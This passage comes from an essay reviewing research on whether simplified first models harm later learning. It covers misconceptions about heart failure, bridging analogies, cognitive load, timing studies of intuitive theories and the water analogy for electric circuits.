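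Spiro and colleagues think that the students' beliefs were more like a network than a chain of reasoning, which fails if one link breaks. Suppose a lecturer persuades a student that isolated heart muscle has no descending limb. The student still remembers the two similar graphs, still sees enlarged hearts in patients with heart failure and still has no other explanation ready, and could easily work back from these to the belief the lecturer had just removed. Because the student is thinking about a long fibre, a full ventricle and a big heart, size also comes to seem important in its own right after a while.

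Errors can also spread from one topic to another. Students who think that a compliant vessel just gives way can easily come to think that blood sits in the veins, which are very compliant, and that the pressure there is like the pressure in a bucket of water. If they assume that vessels are passive, only narrowness seems able to oppose the flow. They end up believing that the heart alone moves the blood, although the recoil of the arteries keeps it moving between beats.

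The network is plausible, but Spiro and colleagues reconstructed it from interviews and call it a hypothesis. Students rarely said outright that heart muscle is like leg muscle. The researchers inferred this belief because students used the leg-muscle curve when discussing the heart. The published count also covers only the final explanation of heart failure, not the beliefs underneath it, so readers cannot check whether students who held one of these beliefs were more likely to hold the others. A better test would be to correct one belief and see whether it returns, and whether it returns less often when teachers have also corrected the related beliefs.

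Correct ideas also support one another in someone who understands a subject well, and Spiro and colleagues rely on this in their proposals for teaching. They want students to build so many connections between correct ideas that if you start to go wrong, "you are likely to touch something that sets you right". Mutual support can therefore explain why a set of beliefs is stable, but not why people came to hold the false set rather than the correct one. To explain that, the researchers need the other parts of their account, especially that the simple ideas came first and were easier to think with.

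### Knowledge shields

People can also defend a belief by explaining away the evidence against it. Feltovich, Coulson and Spiro later called the arguments people use to do this "knowledge shields". According to *Cognitive Rigidity*, an article on the medical education website LITFL, this work dates from 2001 and describes more than 20 shields that paediatric cardiologists used to dismiss contrary evidence and hold on to a wrong initial diagnosis.

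The earlier work on students contains the beginnings of this idea. Spiro and colleagues say that a student may fail to notice that new material conflicts with a simple model, or may notice and reinterpret the material to fit. If neither is possible, the student makes a small repair to the model instead of rethinking it. For example, a student who believed in overstretching could accept everything a lecturer said about weak activation and treat it as one more thing that goes wrong once the heart has stretched. The students in Chi's work did much the same when they learned that blood goes to the lungs and assumed that it was delivering oxygen there.

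People protect all kinds of beliefs in this way, however. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* describes research by Kuhn and others in which people failed to acknowledge evidence that conflicted with their theories, or adjusted or ignored it. People with only a moderate belief in a theory often changed it to fit the evidence, but did not consider what else the change implied. These findings do not depend on the theory being a simplification or coming from a teacher. The cardiologists were specialists defending a judgement about one patient, which is very different from a student defending a model learned in the first year. Shields may well help to explain why a misconception lasts, but they would protect a complicated misconception just as well as a simple one.

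Arguments that explain away contrary evidence would protect a correct idea too, which is partly why people use them. LITFL points out that anyone who discarded a mental model at the first anomaly would probably end up understanding less. A cardiologist whose diagnoses are usually right should suspect an odd test result before abandoning the diagnosis. But the argument that a result is probably a fluke is sound in one case and protects a misconception in the next, and the person making it may not be able to tell which.

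### Whether warnings fade

Spiro and colleagues say that telling students where a simple model fails is not enough. They write that when teachers or textbooks attach warnings to an analogy, "the result over time tends to be the same", and students retain only the core of the analogy. They still recommend paying more attention to how analogies fail, reasoning that people are more likely to avoid a pitfall if they know about it. But they think only another analogy, equally vivid and chosen to correct the first, is strong enough to compete with it.

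The researchers' evidence is the misconceptions they found despite such warnings, both in the open-ended interviews and in studies where analogies came up while they were asking about something else. They did not compare students who had been warned with students who had not, so warnings might have prevented many misconceptions among the students who showed none.

Interviews at one point in a course also cannot support the words "over time." To show that a warning fades, a researcher has to establish that students once understood it and later lost that understanding. In a single interview, those students would look the same as students who never understood the warning.

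The two best-described cases do not quite fit the claim. Students mostly came up with the comparison between the heart and a single fibre themselves, so the textbook's note about the dip in the heart's curve may have been the only warning they could forget. The most obvious warning about the plumbing analogy would be that blood vessels, unlike pipes, are not rigid, but the students already knew that.

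That suggests a different reason why warnings fail. A warning such as "real vessels stretch" corrects a factual error but leaves the student to work out the consequences, which is the hard part. A student could remember it for years and still reason as if the vessels were pipes. If so, it might work much better to spell out the consequence, which is that stretching and recoil themselves use and return energy. Spiro and colleagues did not test this. Later controlled trials have compared different kinds of corrective teaching, and they are a better guide to whether warnings work.

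## The case for starting with simple models

Every expert began with simple and partly wrong ideas. Smith, diSessa and Roschelle (1994) argue in *Misconceptions Reconceived* that it would be very hard to explain how people become experts if such ideas only got in the way.

By then, researchers had been cataloguing misconceptions in science and mathematics for nearly two decades. They commonly held that misconceptions interfere with learning and that teachers should confront them and replace them with correct ideas. But people interpret a new lesson using the ideas they already have. If a student's existing ideas about motion are all faulty, and faulty ideas obstruct learning, the student has nothing to build the correct idea from. The student also cannot tell that the correct idea is better, because judging between two explanations takes knowledge too.

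Smith and colleagues accept that students often keep making these errors after good teaching. They object that researchers mostly set problems on which students' ideas fail, and so never found out where the same ideas work.

Some students, for example, said that 4/6 is larger than 6/9 because sixths are larger than ninths. The two fractions are equal, but the students' reasoning works whenever the numerators match, as with 4/6 and 4/9. People who had mastered fractions used the same rule and knew when it applied. Some had extended it slightly, judging that 8/11 is greater than 7/15 because 8 is close to 7 and elevenths are larger than fifteenths. The novices could keep their rule but needed to learn when to use it.

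Physics experts also seem to keep some everyday ideas. Smith and colleagues reinterpret an older study in which a novice and an expert tried to work out how hard to push a large cart so that two small carts stay in place on it. One small cart sits on top, tied by a string over a pulley to the other, which hangs at the front. The novice suggested that wind might push back on the top cart and hold the hanging one up. The expert appealed to a "pseudoforce", the backward push that passengers feel when a car accelerates. Both were looking for something to balance the hanging weight, but the expert chose a suitable force and could presumably turn the rough answer into a proper one.

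This evidence is thin because it is only a few sentences from two people. The fraction study compared 10 novices with 11 masters, and some of the masters may never have reasoned as the novices did. The general argument is stronger, but it shows only that learners need *some* useful earlier ideas. A teacher's simplified model might not be one of them, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that some flawed ideas may play no part in expertise.

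### Knowledge in pieces

DiSessa's account of intuitive physics, often called "knowledge in pieces", explains how one idea can be both useful and misleading. On this account, a beginner has a great many small intuitions, which diSessa calls p-prims, rather than a wrong theory of physics that a teacher could replace. Most of these intuitions come from everyday experience. Each is right in some contexts and wrong in others, and a question brings one or a few of them to mind.

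Many people say that summer comes when the earth is closest to the sun. For the northern hemisphere this is backwards, because the earth is farthest away in July. Some of these people may never have thought about it until someone asked, and may have made up an answer from the intuition that things get hotter closer to a source of heat, rather than from an existing false theory of the earth's orbit. That intuition is right for campfires, so a teacher has no reason to remove it. The teacher needs to bring a different one to mind, such as that a torch beam spreads its light more thinly when it hits the floor at a slant.

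On this view, people learn mostly by reorganising intuitions they already have. They come to use an intuition in more situations or in fewer, and connect it with others until they can reason consistently. In an example from the Chartered College of Teaching's *Misconceptions, p-prims and bridging analogies in Physics teaching*, students find it hard to accept that matt-black surfaces are good at both absorbing and emitting infrared radiation, perhaps because they have just learned that a good insulator is a bad conductor. The article relays a suggestion that teachers first ask them about a good netball player, who is effective at both throwing and catching.

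On this account, the medical students who blamed heart failure on overstretched fibres had wrongly applied a true fact about leg muscle to the heart. A lecturer who told them only that the overstretching theory was wrong might leave them unsure what to do with what they knew about leg muscle.

But Spiro and colleagues could accept nearly all of this. They differ in expecting students to have great trouble when they must stop using an idea in a setting where it seems to work, even if the process is called "reorganisation". Knowledge in pieces fits best where answers change with the wording of the question, as they would if people assembled them on the spot. The students' beliefs about the heart seem to have been more settled.

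### From a spring to a table

John Clement, who studies science teaching at the University of Massachusetts, has built lessons on students' correct intuitions. The best-known lesson concerns a book on a table. Physicists say the table pushes up on the book with a force equal to the book's weight, but many students deny this and say the table is merely in the way.

*Roles for Explanatory Models and Analogies in Conceptual Change* (Clement, 2013) describes a lesson that starts with a hand pressing down on a spring. Most students agree that the spring pushes back. Clement calls such a case an "anchor" because it brings out a widely held intuition that roughly agrees with physics. The teacher then asks about a book on a foam pad, which sags, then a book on a thin flexible board, which bends, and finally a book on a table. The foam and the board are "bridging analogies". Students who see no likeness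 between a spring and a table may see one between a spring and foam, and between foam and a board.

The steps work because the physics is the same throughout. For a springy support, the upward force *F* is roughly

*F* = *kx*,

where *k* is the stiffness of the support and *x* is how far it gives way. A book at rest needs the same *F* whatever it lies on, so a support a thousand times stiffer gives way a thousandth as far. A table does bend under a book, but by too little to see. The teacher can demonstrate this by bouncing a beam of light off a mirror on a desk and having someone stand on the desk, which shifts the spot of light on the wall. The unit ends by encouraging students to picture all solid matter as particles joined by springy bonds, so they never have to discard the spring they started with. (The multiple analogies of Spiro and colleagues work differently, because each new analogy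 there corrects an earlier one.)

Stephens and Clement (2008) report in *Anchoring Student Reasoning in Prior Knowledge* that classes' average test score rose from 24.7 per cent correct before the unit to 79.2 per cent after it, a gain of about 55 percentage points. Classes taught in the usual way gained 28 points. In a later unit from the same course, on the equal forces between colliding objects, classes gained 44 points, compared with 14.5 for those taught in the usual way.

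These differences are large, but the people reporting them also helped develop the lessons. The results also cannot show how much of the gain came from bridging, because the lessons used other techniques too. The mirror demonstration gives students evidence against their belief that desks are rigid, and the picture of springy particles gives them a mechanism. Some students changed their minds at each of these stages, so Clement thinks each technique helped some students.

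A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of bridging analogies. Brown and Clement (1987) interviewed 21 high school students who had never studied physics, 14 of whom said that a table does not push up on a book. They split these 14 into two matched groups and gave one a written explanation that used bridging analogies and the other an explanation that used more standard examples. The bridging group did significantly better on both the book-and-table problem and new problems, and found its explanation easier to understand and believe. With so few students, the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

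A first model that seems obvious to a teacher may not work as an anchor for students, so teachers have to try it out. Clement's group expected students to agree that a brick wall exerts a force on a fist that punches it, because anyone who had punched a wall would remember it. Only 40 per cent agreed, and only 22 per cent were confident of it. By contrast, 93 per cent answered correctly about the hand on the spring. In another case, about colliding railway cars, even a student who got the anchor right could not apply the idea to ordinary objects.

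### Working memory and the right amount of help

Another argument for starting simple comes from cognitive load theory, developed by the psychologist John Sweller and others. People can hold only a little new information in working memory, the part of memory used for conscious thinking. In this theory, material is hard when the learner has to consider several interacting elements at once to understand any of them. A long list of foreign words need not be hard in this sense, because one can learn each word separately. An equation with five unfamiliar symbols may overwhelm a beginner. An expert has the same working memory limits but has stored the whole equation in long-term memory as a single unit.

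If so, a beginner may learn almost nothing from a complex system presented all at once. According to the theory, teachers should first teach the elements separately, even though students will not fully understand them, and then teach the whole system.

Blayney, Kalyuga and Sweller (2015), in *Using Cognitive Load Theory to Tailor Instruction*, tested this on first-year accounting students, using spreadsheets. One problem asked how much raw material a factory should order. A student first works out that stocks must grow by 3 units, adds this to the month's expected sales to get 123 units of production, and multiplies by the 50 kilograms that each unit needs. Some students entered each step in its own cell, while others had to put the whole calculation into one formula. Both groups could look at worked examples and took a test at the end of the 50-minute session.

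In an earlier experiment that Blayney and colleagues describe, less prepared students learned more from the separate steps, as expected from the theory, while more prepared students did about equally well with either format. In the 2015 experiment, with 171 students, the more knowledgeable students by contrast did better with the single formula, and the less knowledgeable showed no significant difference. The 2015 students had averaged 2.56 out of 5 on the same preliminary test, compared with 1.60 for the earlier students, so even the weaker among them may have known enough to manage without the steps. In a second experiment, students whose format matched their prior knowledge did better than students who received a format at random.

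Researchers call this pattern the expertise reversal effect. Help that a beginner needs can hold back someone more advanced, who has to read it and reconcile it with what they already know. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and others, which combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did about half a standard deviation better with more support, while those with more knowledge did 0.43 standard deviations better with less.

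Expertise reversal differs from the warning by Spiro and colleagues that what helps at the introductory stage may hurt at the advanced stage, though the two sound alike. In expertise reversal, the harm comes from giving people help they no longer need, and a teacher can end the harm by withdrawing the help. Spiro and colleagues worry about help that ended long ago but left a false idea behind. A medical student might have had the right amount of support in every year of the course and still believe that hearts fail by overstretching.

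The accounting experiments also provide little evidence about entrenchment, because participants were tested within the hour. The separate steps were all true. Adding up the parts of a materials budget gives the right answer, whereas the medical students went wrong by assuming that a heart is the sum of its fibres. Cognitive load theory gives teachers good reason to present less at once, but they cannot use it to work out which things can safely be left until later.

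### Models designed for revision

In the 1980s, Barbara White and John Frederiksen built a computer tutor that taught electric circuits through a sequence of increasingly complete models. With the first models, students worked out only whether a bulb would be on or off. Later ones dealt with changes, such as whether the bulb would get brighter if a resistance fell, and quantities came last. White and Frederiksen wanted each model to be good enough for the problems at its stage and compatible with the next, so that students could add to it without unlearning it.

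The obvious reply to the medical studies is that a better first model might not have caused the misconception. Nobody designed the frog's leg muscle model as a first step towards understanding the heart, and the studies could not establish that it was the cause.

White later used a similar approach for force and motion. According to Clement, students played more than forty short computer games set in a world without friction and learned one step at a time. Brown and Clement taught inertia through two partial ideas, a "keeps going tendency" in moving objects and a "holdback tendency" in objects that someone tries to move. Students learned the two ideas separately and then combined them into one concept. Clement reports large gains over comparison classes.

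Clement and his colleague Melvin Steinberg have done the same for circuits, but with first models that are partly wrong. Students often think that only a battery can power a bulb. The teacher lets them light one briefly without a battery, using a large capacitor, a device that stores charge. A comparison with air escaping from a tyre then helps them explain what they saw. Each revision is small enough for students to suggest part of it themselves, and the teacher keeps whatever was right in the old model. Classes taught this way have also made large gains over comparison groups, with especially large gains in confidence among female students.

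Another case comes from Clement's account of Buckley's research on a class that studied the circulatory system without direct instruction. The most successful student started with a partial and faulty model and kept improving it. She fitted each new fact into the model, and using it to make predictions raised questions that led her to find out more. Spiro and colleagues found nearly the opposite on much the same subject. But this was one student, and the approach worked less well for her classmates. Perhaps she succeeded because she habitually tested her model, which she might have done from any starting point.

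Most of the comparison classes in this research followed ordinary courses, which differ from the planned sequences in many ways besides where they start. The gains show that students can progress from a simple model to a better one, but not that they did better than they would have by starting with the fuller model, taught just as carefully.

### What remains in dispute

The two sides agree more than they appear to. Spiro and colleagues accept simple teaching for well-structured material, such as most classroom physics and presumably a materials budget, and they warn against introducing complexity before students can cope with it. Among the supporters of simple models, Blayney and colleagues say students must work on the whole problem after learning its separate steps. Clement acknowledges that students draw false conclusions from analogies, and cites a study of school classes in which many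 students thought atoms were alive and divided like cells.

Both expect most learners to begin with something simple, and both want them to move on. They disagree about whether a teacher can build a first model that students will later extend, or whether students will tend to defend whatever they learned first. Spiro and colleagues could answer that the successful sequences are mostly about physics, a well-structured subject, and that each model in them is revised within hours or weeks. A student who has passed two years of exams with a simple model has had much longer to get used to it.

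One possible test uses the equations for blood flow. When the flow is steady, the fuller equation reduces to the simple one, *P* = *RQ*. A teacher could therefore say in the first lesson that pressure both overcomes resistance and speeds the blood up, but that in a water pipe with steady flow it only has to overcome resistance. Students would still have only resistance to think about, but they would have a framework for adding the rest later.

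Researchers could randomly assign students to three first lessons. One group would learn about resistance alone, another would learn about resistance and be told that acceleration is being set to zero, and a third would study pulsing flow from the beginning. All would later take the same full course. Months afterwards, the researchers would ask why the density of blood matters and count the students who answered that dense blood is thick and so meets more resistance. They would then ask directly about acceleration to find out which students knew the right answer but hadn't used it. They would need about 90 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in this error from 50 to 30 per cent.

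Testing after a delay is essential. Clement describes a study in which two groups of fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds were taught about the seasons in different ways. The groups gave fairly similar answers straight after the lessons, but on later tests one group's answers got worse as the old misconceptions came back.

If the students who began with pulsing flow made the fewest errors, Spiro and colleagues would be right that even a carefully designed simplification does lasting harm. If those students were confused at the start and never caught up, the result would favor the argument from working memory. A difference between the two groups that began with resistance would help teachers most, because it would mean that telling students what a model leaves out is enough to let them revise it later.

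## The view that first ideas survive beside correct ones

Many small children believe that the sun goes round the earth, because the sun appears to cross the sky and the ground feels still. Some psychologists think this first idea never goes away. In their view, learning that the earth goes round the sun adds a second idea beside it, and whenever a question brings both to mind, the person has to hold back the first to answer correctly.

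Psychologists call the survival of an old idea beside the correct one "coexistence", and holding back the old idea "inhibition". Coexistence could occur without inhibition, since an old idea might survive but be easy to ignore. Asking people what they believe doesn't help much, because someone who holds back the old idea gives the same answer as someone who no longer has it. Researchers have therefore mostly timed people's answers, and a few have scanned their brains.

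### Timing true-or-false answers

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 undergraduates to judge quickly but carefully whether 200 scientific statements were true or false. The statements covered ten subjects, including astronomy, evolution and fractions, and came in sets of four with similar wording. In one set, two statements are "intuitive" because a child and an astronomer would agree on them: the moon revolves around the earth, and the sun does not revolve around the moon. The other two are "counterintuitive" because the child and the astronomer would disagree about whether the sun revolves around the earth and whether the earth revolves around the sun.

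If the child's theory has survived the lessons, the counterintuitive statements bring two conflicting answers to an adult's mind. The adult needs extra time to choose between them and sometimes chooses wrongly. This conflict would not slow the adult down if the lessons had replaced the theory.

The students were less accurate on the counterintuitive statements in all ten subjects. They were also slower, by between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds depending on the subject, on answers that took nearly four seconds on average. The delay was statistically significant in eight of the ten subjects.

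A larger version of the study, published in 2012, tested 150 students, according to Occidental College, where Shtulman works. Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, give its effect sizes as 0.91 for accuracy and 0.74 for speed. These are values of partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation that the type of statement accounts for, after setting aside each person's overall accuracy or speed. Values this high mean that the effect was very consistent from person to person, but they don't show that the delays were long.

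The mistakes are weaker evidence than the delays. In the 2011 study, students got 47 per cent of the counterintuitive statements about evolution right and 50 per cent of those about mechanics, which is no better than guessing. Many of the students had probably never accepted the scientific account, so they had no correct idea for the old one to coexist with. Shtulman and Valcarcel found much the same delays when they counted only correct answers, but some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, and people may guess slowly.

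The delay also appears when people know the answers. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, used only statements about life and matter, such as one about whether bubbles have weight. Students judged most of them correctly, in about a second, but their correct answers took about 0.12 seconds longer when the statement was counterintuitive.

Shtulman and Valcarcel expected an old idea to interfere less the longer a person had known the scientific one. They report a longer delay for subjects people usually master after age ten (0.51 seconds) than for those they master earlier (0.38 seconds). But the times they list for each subject average about 0.30 seconds for the later subjects and 0.38 for the earlier ones. This reverses the reported pattern, so their timings are poor evidence that old ideas interfere less over time.

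### Experts and deadlines

Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, gave the same kind of test to 104 students and 48 older adults, whose average age was 65. The delay was 0.36 seconds for the students and 0.69 seconds for the older adults. The older adults' slower answers overall explain only part of this difference, because their answers took about 50% longer but their delay was nearly twice as long.

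Ten of the older adults were science professors. They were much more accurate than the others but still slower on the counterintuitive statements. The delay was 0.46 seconds for them, 0.82 for humanities professors and 0.72 for people who were not professors. These differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but with only ten scientists, the study could easily have missed a real benefit of expertise. Each professor was also an expert in only a few of the ten subjects.

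These experiments asked people to be quick but set no deadline. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (Kelemen, Rottman and Seston, 2013), physical scientists from leading American universities judged whether explanations were true, either at speed or in their own time. Some of the explanations wrongly gave natural things a purpose, for example that moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion. The scientists accepted more of these when they had to hurry, but they remained accurate on other statements, so haste had not simply made them careless.

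The scientists accepted fewer false purpose-based explanations than students or members of the public, but in a second experiment they did no better than humanities scholars. Perhaps long education helps and scientific training adds little. But as Shtulman and Young point out, a string theorist may think about moss no more often than anyone else. The experiment shows that experts fall back on purpose-based explanations outside their own field, but not whether a moss specialist would do so when explaining moss.

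### Other reasons for a slow answer

A counterintuitive statement may simply be harder to verify. People can see that 12/13 is greater than 1/13 by comparing the numerators, but seeing that 1/13 is greater than 1/30 takes an extra step, even for someone who never had the wrong idea, because they have to remember that a larger denominator makes a smaller fraction. Fractions produced the longest delays in both the 2011 and 2016 studies.

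Some statements are also ambiguous. The researchers counted "Fire is composed of matter" as false, but a flame consists largely of hot gas and glowing soot, so a chemist has good reason to hesitate. Shtulman and Legare consider the related objection that people pause over "air has weight" to decide whether "weight" has its everyday or scientific meaning. They reply that professional scientists show the delay too, despite a lifetime of using the scientific meaning. But scientists are also the people most likely to notice an ambiguity.

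Shtulman and Legare tested whether familiar wording could explain the delays. People might agree quickly that tigers are alive only because they have often seen the words "tiger" and "alive" together. They had 134 students judge statements about life and matter, and counted how often the key words of each statement occurred together in a database of millions of documents. They also had students rate how well each thing fitted the intuitive theory, for instance whether it moves by itself or has goals. The ratings accounted for 26 per cent of the variation between statements in how quickly students judged them, and the word counts accounted for 5 per cent. For accuracy, the figures were 35 and 10 per cent.

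Wording is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. But the ratings may partly measure how typical a thing is. People agree faster that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is, although few ever had a theory of birds that excluded penguins. Algae may likewise be atypical living things, in which case a slow answer about them need not come from a childhood theory.

Shtulman and Young tried to remove the delay by teaching. Their students took a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter, which corrected common misconceptions. Their accuracy on counterintuitive statements about the subject they studied rose from 81 to 92 per cent. The delay shrank slightly, but no more than it did for the other subject, so practice at the task probably explains the change. Shtulman and Young conclude that teaching helps people choose the scientific answer without removing the conflict. Their conclusion is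 plausible, but a delay caused by difficult or atypical examples would also survive a short tutorial.

Research on Alzheimer's disease avoids some of these problems. Shtulman and Harrington describe a study by Zaitchik and Solomon in which patients, under no time pressure, tended to say that the sun and the wind are alive and that trees and flowers are not. Healthy people of the same age rarely did. The disease may have weakened the patients' ability to suppress the childhood idea, or it may have destroyed what they learned later. Either way, the idea seems to have lasted about seventy years, unless the patients formed it again from the same everyday experience.

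### Brain scans of experts and novices

In 2014 Masson and colleagues, at the Université du Québec à Montréal, scanned physics and humanities students while they judged whether pictures of simple electric circuits were correct. Some pictures showed circuits that could not work, such as a lit bulb joined to a battery by a single wire. According to *Neural and Cognitive Underpinnings of Counterintuitive Science and Maths Reasoning in Adolescence* (Dumontheil, Brookman-Byrne and colleagues, 2022), the physics students accurately judged 93 per cent of the correct circuits and 99 per cent of the incorrect ones. The humanities students scored 4 and 2 per cent, so they were consistently wrong rather than guessing, as people with a misconception would be.

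When judging the impossible circuits, the physics students had more activity than the humanities students in brain regions associated with inhibition. The Montreal group, in a summary for the educational organisation LEARN Quebec, takes this to mean that experts still have to overcome the novices' mistake. The sample was probably small, since a 2010 conference abstract from the same university, *Brain-based mechanisms underlying conceptual change in electricity*, describes a similar experiment with 10 experts and 11 novices.

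A brain region that is active during inhibition may also be active during many other tasks. Dumontheil and colleagues object that the earlier studies did not include a standard test of inhibition for the same people, so researchers could not compare brain activity across the two tasks. They had 34 adolescents answer counterintuitive questions in science and mathematics and do inhibition tasks, such as holding back from pressing a button. The detailed patterns of activity matched only in the parietal cortex, in areas usually linked to working memory and visual attention. Counterintuitive questions may therefore require more attention without requiring people to suppress anything.

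Versteeg, Hafkemeijer and colleagues (2020), in *An Understanding of (Mis)Understanders*, ran a similar experiment on blood flow with medical and biomedical students in Leiden. Short films showed a blood cell entering a narrow part of a vessel and either speeding up or slowing down. Many people expect it to slow down, as cars do where a road narrows. But blood hardly compresses, so the same volume has to pass every point each second, and its speed is

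*v* = *Q*/*A*,

where *Q* is the flow and *A* is the area of the vessel's cross-section. If the area halves, the speed doubles.

All the students had learned this in their courses, but of the 47 whom the researchers analysed, 27 got nearly every film of a narrowed vessel wrong, while the other 20 got nearly every one right. Those 20 had no more activity than the 27 in brain regions linked to inhibition, and they judged films of narrowed vessels as quickly as films of plain ones.

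Within the group that understood, some areas at the front of the brain responded more when blood slowed down in a narrow vessel than when it flowed steadily through a plain one. But mostly the same areas responded when blood suddenly changed speed in a plain vessel, which almost nobody accepted as correct. The students may just have noticed that something was wrong with the film. That could also explain Masson's result, since a physics student sees something wrong with an impossible circuit and a novice does not.

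Versteeg's experiment does not refute coexistence either. Each student judged the same narrowing 42 times, so they could have decided on an answer at the start and then applied a rule.

### What the view predicts

Suppose a doctor first learned about blood flow from household plumbing and later learned the full account. If the plumbing model has become entrenched, the doctor will misjudge cases in which it fails, even with an hour to think. If the model was a useful first step that the doctor has since extended, haste should cause only ordinary slips. If both accounts survive, the doctor will be right when there is time, but will go wrong when hurried or distracted, or when a case looks like plumbing. The hurried mistakes will also follow from the plumbing model, which distinguishes them from the extra mistakes everybody makes in a hurry.

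The medical students' interviews were long, so haste does not explain their error about heart failure. Supporters of coexistence could say that the students thought of the stretched fibre when asked why hearts fail, and of the better idea when asked directly about activation. But this account could explain either answer to either question, so it predicts very little unless researchers specify beforehand which questions will prompt which idea.

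The coexistence view is closer to the case for simple models than it looks, since Smith and colleagues and diSessa also expect experts to keep many everyday ideas. Shtulman and Harrington think their results favour whole intuitive theories over scattered intuitions, because the delay appeared for at least four of the five concepts tested in every subject. They add that scientists' beliefs are hardly fragmented. But a scientist could hold a coherent theory and still have a few stray intuitions that slow them down. It is hard to tell from the timings whether a delay comes from a rival theory or from a useful intuition that came to mind where it doesn't apply.

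### Everyday ideas and taught ones

Most of the first ideas in these experiments, such as that the sun circles the earth or that plants are not alive, came from everyday experience rather than from teachers. Experience also keeps supporting such ideas, since a sunrise looks the same to an astronomer as to a child. A simplification from a lecture may get no such support after the course ends, so it could fade where an everyday idea would not.

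Fractions are the closest example to a misconception produced by teaching. Children spend years at school on whole numbers, where 30 is always more than 13, and then apply the same rule to fractions, even though 1/30 is less than 1/13. The long delays in judging statements about fractions could mean that the earlier lessons still interfere, but these statements also most obviously needed an extra step, which could explain the delays too.

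In *Addressing sophisticated misconceptions*, Zhou, Javed and Iveson (2025) discuss misconceptions that arise during or after teaching, when students already have some correct knowledge of a subject. They say researchers have rarely studied these, and propose a sequence of analogies to correct five of them in accounting. None of the timing experiments or brain scans described above examined an idea that the researchers knew a teacher had introduced.

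An experiment could test this view with an invented machine, about which nobody has everyday ideas. Half the participants would learn a simplified model of the machine and then the full one, and the other half would learn only the full one. Once everyone could answer every question correctly without time pressure, the researchers would impose a time limit. If the simplified model had survived, only the people who learned it would make the mistakes it predicts. Difficult wording could not explain this difference, because both groups would answer the same questions.

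## Whether the water analogy misleads people about electric current

Electric circuits are a fairly good test of a taught model, though an invented machine would be the cleanest. Teachers commonly tell students that electricity flows through wires as water flows through pipes, and this is the most popular analogy for electricity among teachers, according to *Electric fluid to electric current* (2019). Students who say that current "flows" may be picturing water and drawing conclusions about circuits from it, or they may have only borrowed the word and be working out their answers in some other way.

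Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, ran two experiments on this question. They reasoned that if people really think with an analogy, those with different analogies should make different mistakes. They used four small circuits as problems because nobody could solve them just by associating words such as "flow" and "pressure".

### The four circuits

Electric current is the amount of charge that passes a point each second, in amperes. Voltage is the difference in electrical push between two points, such as the two ends of a battery, in volts. Resistance, in ohms, is how strongly a component opposes the current. For an ordinary resistor, Ohm's law connects them:

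*I* = *V*/*R*,

where *I* is the current, *V* is the voltage across the resistor and *R* is its resistance. A 6-volt battery and one 3-ohm resistor therefore give 2 amperes.

If a second resistor is connected in series, one after the other, the whole current passes through both, so the resistance rises to 6 ohms and the current falls to 1 ampere. If it is connected in parallel, side by side with the first, each resistor has the full 6 volts across it and carries 2 amperes, so the battery supplies 4 amperes in total.

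A second battery can also be connected in series or in parallel. Two 6-volt batteries in series give 12 volts, which drives 4 amperes through a single resistor. Two in parallel still give 6 volts, so the current is 2 amperes, the same as with one battery. Each battery supplies half the current, so it lasts longer.

Beginners often start from the rule that more force means more flow and more drag means less. This rule predicts the current correctly in both series circuits but not in either parallel one. People need a better model to get the parallel circuits right, and Gentner and Gentner thought the water and crowd analogies would each help with a different one.

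In the water analogy, a battery is a raised tank of water. The pressure at the outlet depends on the height of the water, so putting a second tank on top of the first doubles the pressure, while putting it beside the first leaves the pressure unchanged. This gives the right answer for batteries. But a resistor becomes a narrow stretch of pipe, which people tend to see as an obstacle, and two obstacles seem to block more of the flow than one however they are arranged.

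Another analogy treats current as a crowd pushing along a corridor and a resistor as a gate. Two gates side by side obviously let more people through than one, but it is much harder to think of anything in a crowd that behaves like a battery.

| Circuit | Total current | Likely answer from picturing water | Likely answer from picturing a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| One battery, one resistor | 2 amperes | (starting point) | (starting point) |
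| Two resistors in series | 1 ampere | Less: right | Less: right |
| Two resistors in parallel | 4 amperes | Less, because there are two obstacles: wrong | More, because there are two gates: right |
| Two batteries in series | 4 amperes | More, because the water stands higher: right | More, because there is more push: right |
| Two batteries in parallel | 2 amperes | The same, because the height is the same: right | Unclear, perhaps more: wrong |

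At a given pressure, two narrow pipes side by side carry more water than one, as anyone can see by opening the second tap on a bath. The mistake about parallel resistors therefore comes from how people picture the pipes, not from how real water behaves.

### What people carry over from water

Gentner and Gentner based their predictions on structure-mapping theory. According to this theory, people who use an analogy match the objects in the base (here, water) with objects in the target (electricity), then carry over the relations between the objects and leave behind most of the objects' own properties. For example, they conclude that a greater voltage drives a greater current, because a greater pressure difference drives a greater flow of water, but they don't conclude that electricity is wet.

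People are also more likely to carry over a relation if it belongs to a connected system. When a teacher compares an atom to the solar system, students could infer that the nucleus is more massive than the electrons, as the sun is more massive than the planets, or that the nucleus is hotter. They tend to make only the first inference, because mass helps explain which body orbits the other and heat does not.

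On this theory, people carry over the relations they believe hold in the base, even if those beliefs are false. A student with a false idea about water could therefore reason correctly and still reach a false idea about electricity.

In one of Gentner and Gentner's interviews, a new analogy apparently changed someone's answer. The person first imagined a pipe that splits and rejoins, decided that it acted like "one big pipe of some obscure description", and predicted that parallel resistors would reduce the current. When the interviewer suggested thinking of a crowd, the person pictured two gates in an arena and soon concluded that twice as many people could get through. A difference in ability cannot explain the change, since the same person gave both answers. But by suggesting another way of thinking, the interviewer also hinted that the first answer was wrong.

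### The experiment with people's own analogies

In the first experiment, 36 high school and college students who knew little physical science compared each of the four circuits with the simple one and said whether the current and the voltage would be greater, equal or less. The researchers asked them only afterwards how they had pictured electricity.

Gentner and Gentner analysed the 7 students who reported picturing a fluid on all four problems and the 8 who reported picturing moving objects on all four. The fluid group included only students who also answered two questions about water tanks correctly. As predicted, the fluid group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the moving-objects group did better on resistors, especially in parallel. This crossover is more persuasive than a simple difference in scores, because a group that was just better at physics would have done better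 on both.

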